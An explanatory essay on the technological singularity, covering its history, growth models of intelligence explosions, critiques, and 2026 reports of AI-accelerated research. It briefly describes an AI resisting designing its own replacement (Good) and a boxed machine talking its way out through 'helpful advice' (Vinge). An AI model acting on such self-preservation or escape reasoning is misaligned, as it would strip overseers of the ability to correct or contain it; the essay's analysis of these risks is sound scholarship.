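# The technological singularity as a decisive threshold for civilisation

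## What is a technological singularity, and why is it called a threshold?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast for people to predict or manage. Most writers who expect one think it would come from AI systems that do AI research. Such systems would help build better systems, which would do the research faster, until years of ordinary progress took months or less. Mathematicians were discussing a version of the idea in the 1950s, a novelist gave it its present name in the 1980s, and in 2026 the heads of some AI companies said it had begun. Many researchers doubt that it can happen.

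Many people who take the idea seriously also believe that the decisions people make shortly before and during that period will settle whether civilisation survives and what it becomes. This threshold claim goes well beyond predicting a singularity, since a period of bewildering change could pass and leave every important question open.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three forms of this loop, partly by speed. AI can improve the software, which takes only as long as training a new model. It can also improve chip technology, or speed up chip production, which requires waiting for new factories. An intelligence explosion happens when the loop fits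 years of AI advances into months or less. The transition is the period from when AI does most AI research to when superintelligence is at work in the world.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend it to have. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct them. A system can be misaligned without any loss of control, as when a chatbot has bad aims but its makers can still switch it off and retrain it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might count as one, even if billions of people were alive under it.

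### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technological change through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not carry on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, which takes up one sentence of a long obituary and does not mention thinking machines.

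In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, however closely one zooms in. Later writers on growth usually use "mathematical singularity" for a different case, a point at which a quantity simply rises to infinity. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann had the technical sense in mind. He adds that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were right, but that after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once.

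The idea that machines might overtake people developed separately. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In four sentences of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Turing's wartime colleague, the statistician I. J. Good (1959), described both how machine intelligence could run away and the alignment problem. A good enough machine could design an even better one, and at that point an "explosion" would occur. Good thought that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

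Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the steps. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, spending many times as much would produce the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a little more would produce that of the baby Newton. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He also wanted only one such machine to exist in the end, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He guessed the date would be 1978.

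The most quoted version comes from a paper by Good (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso is odd, because the machine would already have to be docile before it could explain how to keep it so. Good nevertheless began the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he saw danger in delay as well as in building one badly.

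Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor and science-fiction novelist, said in a 2001 interview that he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The interview is quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He thought his idea differed somewhat from von Neumann's. Both involved an unknowable future, but for Vinge the reason was that technology would create something smarter than humans. In a January 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, reprinted in the same entry, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. He was writing partly about a problem for science-fiction authors, who he said could set a story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war in between held progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

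Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed several routes to superhuman intelligence (computers, networks, close links between people and computers, and improved biology) and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that change would then be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster than we do would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals.

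Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the computers of the day might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress in hardware might level off before closing that gap. But he thought that if the singularity can happen, it will, because competition makes every advance in automation too tempting to forgo. He also doubted that locking the machine up would work. He compared the machine to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge expected that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would also make it clearly less able than machines without such rules.

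Vernor Vinge was slightly more hopeful that people could guide the singularity. He argued that because people start it, they have some freedom to set the initial conditions, just as small things trigger even the largest avalanche. But he added that the right nudge may not be clear. He had hoped that raising human abilities by linking people with computers would be safer than building separate AI, but he concluded only that it might give people more options. He considered outcomes ranging from physical extinction, which he suspected was not the most frightening possibility, to a world in which humans become their own successors.

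In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) brought the idea to a wide public and redefined it as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He called this period "neither utopian nor dystopian". Growth rates would stay finite but look vertical, at least to people who had not enhanced themselves. Kurzweil (2006) used the word "threshold" a year later in *Reinventing humanity*, where he wrote that humanity was on the threshold of the most transformative event in its history.

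Two decades later, in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept his date of around 2045. He described the event as a merger in which people expand their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud, and he stressed that "singularity" is a metaphor for how hard such a shift is to comprehend with present-day intelligence. He expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as the shift happens. If he is right, the change might never become unmanageable for those who take part.

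### Three meanings and three kinds of threshold

By this time, people used "singularity" for claims that were hard to reconcile. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. He argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. The schools also imply quite different ideas of what a threshold would be.

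The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which let forecasters predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. On this view, the threshold is a date people can prepare for, but the smooth curve doesn't determine how the crossing will turn out.

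Yudkowsky placed Vinge in what he called the event horizon school, named after the boundary around a black hole from which no signal returns. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones would make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, since anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. On this view, the threshold limits what people can foresee, which gives them a reason to act early, while they still understand their situation. But if the strong claim is right, acting early is pointless, because nobody could tell which preparations would help. However, a spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still be confident that it will win, because the spectator knows its goal. People may likewise be able to foresee the results of a smarter machine's actions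 without foreseeing the details, as long as they know its aims.

Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn raise intelligence, creating a feedback loop. According to the strong claim, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others, a single one leads to ten in all, counting itself, before the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117, and the rounds keep growing. The threshold in this view is a tipping point, and what people do before it could matter a great deal because the process may carry forward whatever aims they gave the first systems.

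Yudkowsky's example of a contradiction is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast conflicts with both the strong event-horizon claim that people cannot predict what follows superhuman minds and the strong explosion claim that progress will not keep its old pace once those minds do the work.

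The claim that the singularity is a threshold rests mostly on the intelligence explosion, a process that runs away, and partly on the comparison with an event horizon, because people on the near side cannot see well where the process is going. The crossing could be gradual, taking years rather than happening at a single moment. In the slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge distinguishes a hard takeoff, which takes a very short time, from a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose exact beginning and end people might dispute.

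### Maxwell's watershed

If the explosion would end in the same place whatever anyone did beforehand, civilisation would pass a tipping point without having any choice about the outcome. An essay much older than the rest of this debate helps show what choice would require. In February 1873 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell asked, in *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, whether the progress of physics favours determinism over freedom of the will.

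He answered by distinguishing stable conditions, in which an infinitely small change now makes only an infinitely small difference later, from unstable ones, in which such a change can make a finite difference within a finite time. In human life, he wrote, people sometimes find themselves on a physical or moral watershed, where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys they will descend into. He called such places "singular points" and gave as examples a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest, and a small word that starts a war. In each case the system stores energy, and the effect is not proportional to the effort that releases it. He thought every great human achievement depends on using these states when they occur. Vinge used the same idea 120 years later in his image of an avalanche.

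Maxwell's singular points are thus places where small efforts can have very large effects, and in this sense a threshold can be a place of choice. But his essay also shows that instability alone does not make the outcome a choice. Frost can send the rock down as well as a hand can, and then the outcome is an accident. Instability also makes prediction impossible wherever knowledge is only approximate, so a person at such a point may have enormous influence and little idea how to use it. This was Vinge's worry about the right nudge.

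One of Maxwell's minor examples suggests that people who cannot tell which way an unstable system will fall can sometimes make it less unstable. Chemists in his day did not know well what makes the explosive gun-cotton go off. They put less effort into predicting when it would explode than into finding a kind that had never exploded under given conditions, even after long trials with small irregularities in its manufacture and storage.

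### The threshold claim as an argument

Yudkowsky complained that most definitions of the singularity lack separate premises and conclusions. The threshold claim can have both. It rests on five premises:

1. Acceleration: AI progress will speed up sharply.
2. Divergence: the possible outcomes differ enormously, and some of them end civilisation.
3. Permanence: whichever outcome comes will last.
4. Timing: the decisive period is near.
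5. Choice: people can affect which outcome comes.

The conclusion is that the decisions people make in the near future about AI and the transition will determine whether civilisation survives and what it becomes.

Most of these ideas appear in the early texts. Good's 1959 lecture already included the explosion, the choice between utopia and extermination, and the advice about aims, and Vinge placed the event within thirty years. The early texts give less support for permanence. Kurzweil wrote that the singularity would transform life irreversibly, and Vinge that the human era would end, but a change can be irreversible and still leave open what comes after it, as farming did. The threshold claim depends on the stronger idea that a particular outcome, good or bad, stays in place.

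We can see why the argument needs all five premises by imagining a village in one of the two valleys below Maxwell's rock. Someone says that what the villagers do this week will decide whether the village survives. That is true if the rock will come down suddenly, the other valley is empty, nobody could rebuild the village afterwards, the frost will loosen the rock this week, and the villagers can climb up and lean on it.

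The villagers' decision this week would not be decisive if any one part of the story were different. If the rock crept downhill by only a hand's breadth a year, they could watch it and correct its course next spring. If the village stood in neither valley, the direction of the fall would not matter to it. If the villagers could rebuild in a season, a mistake would mean a hard winter but would not decide the village's future. If the frost were five hundred years away, the decision would belong to their descendants. If the rock were too heavy to move, the week might well determine the village's fate, but the villagers' decisions would not affect it.

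Because the claim needs every premise, moderate doubts add up. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, would give all five together about 33%. One can therefore consistently find each premise likely and the threshold claim unlikely. The premises also affect one another. A faster explosion would make a lasting outcome more plausible, because it would leave less time to correct a bad start, but it would also leave people less time to decide anything.

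## When does accelerating progress become a singularity?

The threshold claim starts from acceleration, but progress can accelerate in different ways. In mathematical models, some kinds of growth continue forever without reaching infinity, while others reach it on a calculable date, which is called a mathematical singularity. A technological singularity requires only that change become too fast for people to predict or manage, and either kind of singularity can occur without the other.

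### One equation for several kinds of growth

Models of self-improving AI often start from the equation dA/dt = kA^p. Here A measures how capable or efficient AI systems are, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k is a constant. The growth exponent, p, sets how strongly the current level of A affects further progress.

When p is 0, the speed doesn't depend on A, so A grows linearly, rising by the same amount every year. When p is one half, A grows roughly with the square of time. When p is 1, the speed is proportional to A, so A grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. When p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and the graph of A is a hyperbola that becomes vertical at a definite time.

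In this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If p is 0, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, if p is 1, they all take equally long, and if p is 2, each takes half as long. In that last case, if the first doubling took half a year, the next would take a quarter and the one after that an eighth. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... adds up to 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into a single year. The doubling times also have a finite sum for any other p above 1.

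To find the date, note that A takes a time of dA/(kA^p) to climb a small step dA, because time is distance divided by speed. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives 1/((p−1)kA₀^(p−1)). The quantity kA₀^(p−1) is simply the initial growth rate, meaning the initial speed divided by the initial level. If we write g for it, the result is

time to infinity = 1/((p−1)g).

Suppose that p is 1.5 and that AI systems are at first becoming three times as efficient each year. Then g is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and A reaches infinity after 1/(0.5 × 1.1), or about 1.8, years. The growth rate at any moment is g divided by the fraction of that time remaining. After about 1.6 years, a tenth of the time remains, so progress is ten times as fast as at the start. By then A has risen a hundredfold, whereas steady tripling would have raised it about sixfold. A week before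 the end, progress is nearly 100 times as fast as at the start and A is roughly 10,000 times as high.

The date depends heavily on the exponent p. From the same starting point, growth reaches infinity in about nine years if p is 1.1, but never does if p is exactly 1.

### A forecast of infinity for November 2026

In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a curve of this kind for the human population. They collected 24 estimates of its size, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

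N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The matching growth equation has an exponent of almost exactly 2. As t approaches 2026.87, the divisor shrinks to zero and the population becomes infinite. They gave the day as Friday 13 November 2026, although their own margin of error was five and a half years either way.

Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people, unlike most animals, can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may get better at feeding and protecting its members. In contrast, fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the human population would become infinite.

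The curve matched world population well for decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date of 13 November 2026. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a later re-examination of the model, the population diverged from the curve around 2000. For early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, but the actual population is a little over eight billion.

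The population growth rate fell below the curve long before the total did. On the curve, growth climbs from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000. The real rate peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and then fell, and the total stayed ahead of the curve for so long only because it had built up a lead. *End of the world in 2026?* faults the model for leaving out finite resources, which must eventually matter. But growth slowed because parents in most of the world began to have fewer children, not because of hunger. Food supplies per person were rising at the time.

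In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied a million years of population and economic growth, as the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Kremer found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population, which again implies an exponent of about 2. He explained this as a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas and better technology supports more people. The loop broke after the 1960s because growing wealth no longer led to larger families, though people went on having ideas. AI could close the loop again if companies can turn their earnings and discoveries directly into more AI researchers.

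In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus examined whether an economic singularity was approaching. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computing and information can replace ordinary labour and machinery. His tests on economic data suggested that the singularity was not near. The data predate AI systems that could do much research, so the tests are better evidence about the computer age than about the present.

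### From Good's machine to Chalmers's thesis

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves open how much better each machine would be than its designers. If the first machine were 10% better than its human designers, the second 5% better than the first, and the gains kept halving, each machine would still improve on the last. But no machine would ever be more than about 21% better than the original human designers, so there would be no explosion.

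The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in 2010. His argument moves from AI at the human level to AI above it, and from there to AI as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. He allowed that something might prevent a step, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. For the last step, he assumed that whenever designers become more intelligent, they become better at designing intelligent systems in the same proportion. He called this the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the 73rd generation after the first is about a thousand times better. How quickly that happens depends on how long each generation takes.

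Chalmers thought that doubting the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. He later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper in a journal symposium had tried this. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) challenges the thesis at length.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, notes that Chalmers supports the thesis with a single comparison. Chalmers argues that Alan Turing's design ability differed only a little from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad doubts that the difference in design ability was small. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to do what Turing did, so intelligence and design ability may not rise together. Most importantly, the comparison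 comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that gains would stay proportionate through dozens of later rounds.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a different argument in 2014. He modelled the rate of progress in AI as the effort going into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of improvement requires. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, and recalcitrance falls as the inverse of that intelligence, progress is proportional to intelligence squared (p = 2), and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. Bostrom derived the falling recalcitrance by supposing that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that doubling the density of computer chips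 took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He thinks people should consider this hypothesis unlikely without very strong evidence, because hardly anything sustains accelerating growth for long. He cites the 1960 population curve as a warning that rapid growth can flatten out even when the curve fits past data well.

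The rise in research effort behind computer chips is one of his examples of ideas becoming harder to find. Another comes from medicine, where a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are caught first, and even a better angler can't replace them. Over many rounds of self-improvement, he argues, even a mild decline in research productivity would slow progress substantially.

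He also expects bottlenecks. If AI made nine-tenths of a task instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, the whole task would go only ten times faster. Recursive self-improvement depends on many parts, including chip factories and power stations, and a single slow one can hold up the rest. Physical limits are a further constraint, since transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

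Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil.

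The chess and Go results depend on the measuring scale, though. Ord notes that a player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of their strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. Nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence. Thorstad's objection still has force where the scale is less arbitrary, as with errors in a weather forecast, and it also means that advocates of an explosion should say what they are measuring.

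Harris (2024) condensed the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum in *Summary*, and several readers replied in the comments. One asked what evidence Thorstad would accept short of an actual intelligence explosion, and argued that intelligent search consists largely of finding ways around bottlenecks. Another pointed out that the inputs to AI research can often replace one another. For example, a company short of data can look for methods that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more.

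Both replies weaken the claim that one slow component would stop everything, but some slow processes have no obvious substitute. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, identify training runs, which can take three months or more, as the most important of these. They know of no direct evidence on how much such processes would slow progress.

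Jaime Sevilla, director of the research institute Epoch AI, made a different point in the comments under Harris's summary, though he said he had read only the summary. He wrote that standard models of economic growth already assume that ideas get harder to find, and they still produce hyperbolic growth if AI can do most work and people can use the proceeds to make more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. They were one of his five reasons for doubt, and he had asked for an argument strong enough to outweigh all five. He also said that his paper concerned a technological singularity and that economists could discuss the economic one themselves. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, saw no real distinction between the two, because economists generally regard new technology as the main source of long-run growth.

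### What AI labour does to the research equation

Sevilla's claim sounds paradoxical, but a few lines of algebra explain it. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress that builds in diminishing returns from the start:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ describes the effect of adding researchers, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's efforts, which economists call stepping on toes. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, the fishing-out effect that Thorstad describes. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β. Since β is above zero, technology then grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones attributed the steady exponential progress of the past to growth in the number of people.

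Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI. Let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research work they do with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. The labour force is then L = CA, so anyone who doubles the efficiency of the systems doubles the number of researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, this is the opening equation with p = 1 + λ − β, so the exponent p is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

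If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, then with a fixed human workforce p is 0.5 and technology grows with the square of time. With AI researchers, p is 1.3 and technology in the model reaches infinity in finite time. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but with AI researchers each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. This more than makes up for the harder ideas and raises the growth rate by about 23%. Diminishing returns compound over many rounds, as Thorstad says, but growth in the AI workforce compounds too, and his argument does not show which effect would be stronger.

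The algebra also has weaknesses. Ord notes that when A is defined as efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of labour but no gain in each AI researcher's intelligence. He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, because the systems could also work on making themselves smarter. Chan and colleagues observe that an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case gains in capability would matter more than the model allows. They also warn that economists have tested such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates of an intelligence explosion. The simple version of the model also ignores shortages of data and of computing power for experiments.

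The symbol r has different meanings in different papers. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, called p here, while Chan and colleagues, in the supplement to their paper, use it for the returns to research, λ/β. Both numbers are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but they usually differ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the returns to research are 2 and the growth exponent is 1.25. With efficiency tripling yearly at the start, the model reaches infinity after 3.6 years, but mistakenly using 2 as the exponent would give 0.9 years. The mistake is easy to miss when β is close to 1, because the two numbers are then nearly equal. In the supplement's example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ/β and p are both about 1.39.

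### Why the length of each step decides the matter

All these equations treat progress as continuous, with each tiny improvement immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, AI developers have to train a new model, or at least test a change, before an improvement can contribute to the next one. Ord asks what happens to the mathematical singularity when the equations include these delays.

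He first shows that even in smooth models, growth can be faster than exponential and never reach infinity. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every exponent above 1 makes A reach infinity in finite time. But if the speed is A × log A, then A grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially, and stays finite at every date. The general test for a smooth model is to add up the times needed for all the small steps from the starting level to infinity, as in the calculation of 1/((p−1)g). If the total is finite, there is a mathematical singularity. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes the total finite, so the range of models that grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity is narrow.

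Discrete steps make the zone much wider. Let Aₙ be the level of AI after n rounds of self-improvement. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so A remains finite after any finite number of rounds. If every round takes a month, only 120 rounds fit into ten years, so A is finite after ten years and after any other finite period. Adding A² in each round produces double-exponential growth that never reaches infinity, whereas continuous growth at a rate of A² reaches infinity in finite time.

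A mathematical singularity therefore requires infinitely many trips in a finite time, and the trips must get shorter and shorter. Ord calls the length of the nth trip the generation time, Tₙ, borrowing a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. His theorem gives two conditions, which are jointly necessary and sufficient:

1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total.
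2. The gains in A from all the trips add up to infinity.

He names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many stages. The proof is short. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips are over by any given date, so A is still finite. If the gains add up to a finite number, A stays bounded even after infinitely many trips. But if the times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity, all the trips are over by a certain date, and by then A has passed every finite level.

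A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on get as close to zero as one likes, but their total still grows without limit, though very slowly. The first million add up to about 14. Times that halve with each generation easily meet the condition.

Exceeding one condition cannot make up for falling short on the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. A soon exceeds any physically meaningful value, but there is no mathematical singularity. In another, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to A. Here A does reach infinity, after about 101 units of time. Halfway there, it would have gained only about 69, so if the units were years, a society could live comfortably with this growth for decades. Knowing whether a curve has a vertical asymptote therefore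 helps rather little in judging how hard the growth would be to live through.

### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simple intelligence explosion. Computer speeds were doubling about every two years. If AI systems took over the work of making computers faster, each doubling would also make the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. The doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4, computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

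Ord uses the example because its generation times shrink in the way his theorem requires. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later showed that the times need not halve, as long as computer speeds rise slightly faster than in proportion to the number of generations. But each generation must correspond to a real process, such as building a chip factory or training a model, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can make such processes arbitrarily short.

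Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, about as long as the training runs that Chan and colleagues describe. The first three doublings still take three and a half years and the fourth still takes three months, but every later doubling now takes three months too. After four years, when Solomonoff's computers would be infinitely fast, these computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After five years they are 512 times as fast. Their speed keeps multiplying by 16 every year, which is ordinary exponential growth with no mathematical singularity.

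Still, this exponential is very fast. Five doublings would take a decade at the original pace, but they take fifteen months at the new one. Even with a floor on generation time, growth could be faster than exponential if each three-month trip brought a larger multiple than the last, though it would still never reach infinity. Ord regards this kind of growth as the default once developers increase the gains from each trip but cannot shorten the trips indefinitely.

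He finds a sequence of four phases plausible. Human researchers first produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs. Growth then settles into a faster exponential once generation times cannot get any shorter. Finally, A approaches a ceiling, which chip design, the available data or some flaw in the first systems might set well below the limits of intelligence. In the second phase, a hyperbola could fit the data well for a while, as von Foerster's curve fitted world population, and then fail.

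### Overwhelmed without an infinity

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes in a literal infinity. They mean that the curve may hold over a wide range of capabilities before something interrupts it. Some measures could also reach infinity harmlessly. If a machine goes longer and longer between mistakes until it makes none, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100%, and it might still be useless at everything else.

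A ceiling on AI would matter little to the people alive at the time if it were far above anything they could control, which weakens objections to the singularity that rest on ultimate limits. Thorstad's bottlenecks are a more serious objection because they could slow progress early, though whether they would is an empirical question. Even in his own illustration, where a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, progress could still become up to ten times faster.

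Ord shows that, without assuming a fixed exponent, no measurement of growth over a limited period can prove or rule out a mathematical singularity, because later growth can always change the outcome. Thorstad made the same objection to Chalmers's example, but it also applies to inferring from today's diminishing returns that an explosion cannot come. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after would look like the start of a hyperbola. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the smooth version of the curve would rise more than a thousandfold in a year but never reach infinity.

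For these reasons, the shape of the curve is a poor guide to danger. In the comments on Harris's summary, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simpler test for a singularity: an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade. That requires growth of about 26% a year. The world economy has recently grown around 3% a year, and at that rate it would take nearly 80 years to grow tenfold. Cotton-Barratt thought people might remain easily in control during such a decade. Harris doubted that automating most human work would show that AI could overpower people. Rapid growth or a vertical asymptote is therefore not enough to establish a loss of control.

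Speed alone can still leave people behind. Ord points out that if AI research ran ten times faster, with no change in the shape of its curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of normal progress. If a government took two years to pass a law on AI, the systems it was written for would by then be out of date by twenty years' worth of normal progress.

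## Is AI development accelerating towards that point now?

AI development is probably accelerating at Anthropic, the leading AI company that makes the Claude models. In November 2026, an outside team that had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence. A doubled pace is also well short of a singularity, and the measurements so far can't show whether progress will settle at the new speed or keep accelerating.

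### What the companies count

Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

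The effect of faster coding on research depends on what else researchers do. If they used to spend half their time coding and half thinking, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of thought, even instant coding could only double their code output, because thinking would fill the whole day. An eightfold rise in code output suggests that people now put less thought behind each line, perhaps because they try out many more ideas or throw more code away. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, used the eightfold figure to model how much more Anthropic's researchers get done. He presented the result as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagree. One commenter on his post described testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones only about as often as before.

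Anthropic has also published scores on internal tasks. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In another test, each new model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public. The second test also covers only one task, which can be scored by timing the code, and most research can't be scored that simply.

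Anthropic's broadest measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In its September post on the measure, Anthropic noted that it used its own models to rate the work, so the measured share could change if the models rated more generously, even if Claude did no more of the work. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research and development would go only a third faster overall.

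OpenAI and Google have described their use of AI more loosely. OpenAI reports AI assistance in practically every part of the company, and Google in almost all work that involves writing code, though to different degrees. Chan and colleagues find the companies' reporting uneven. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

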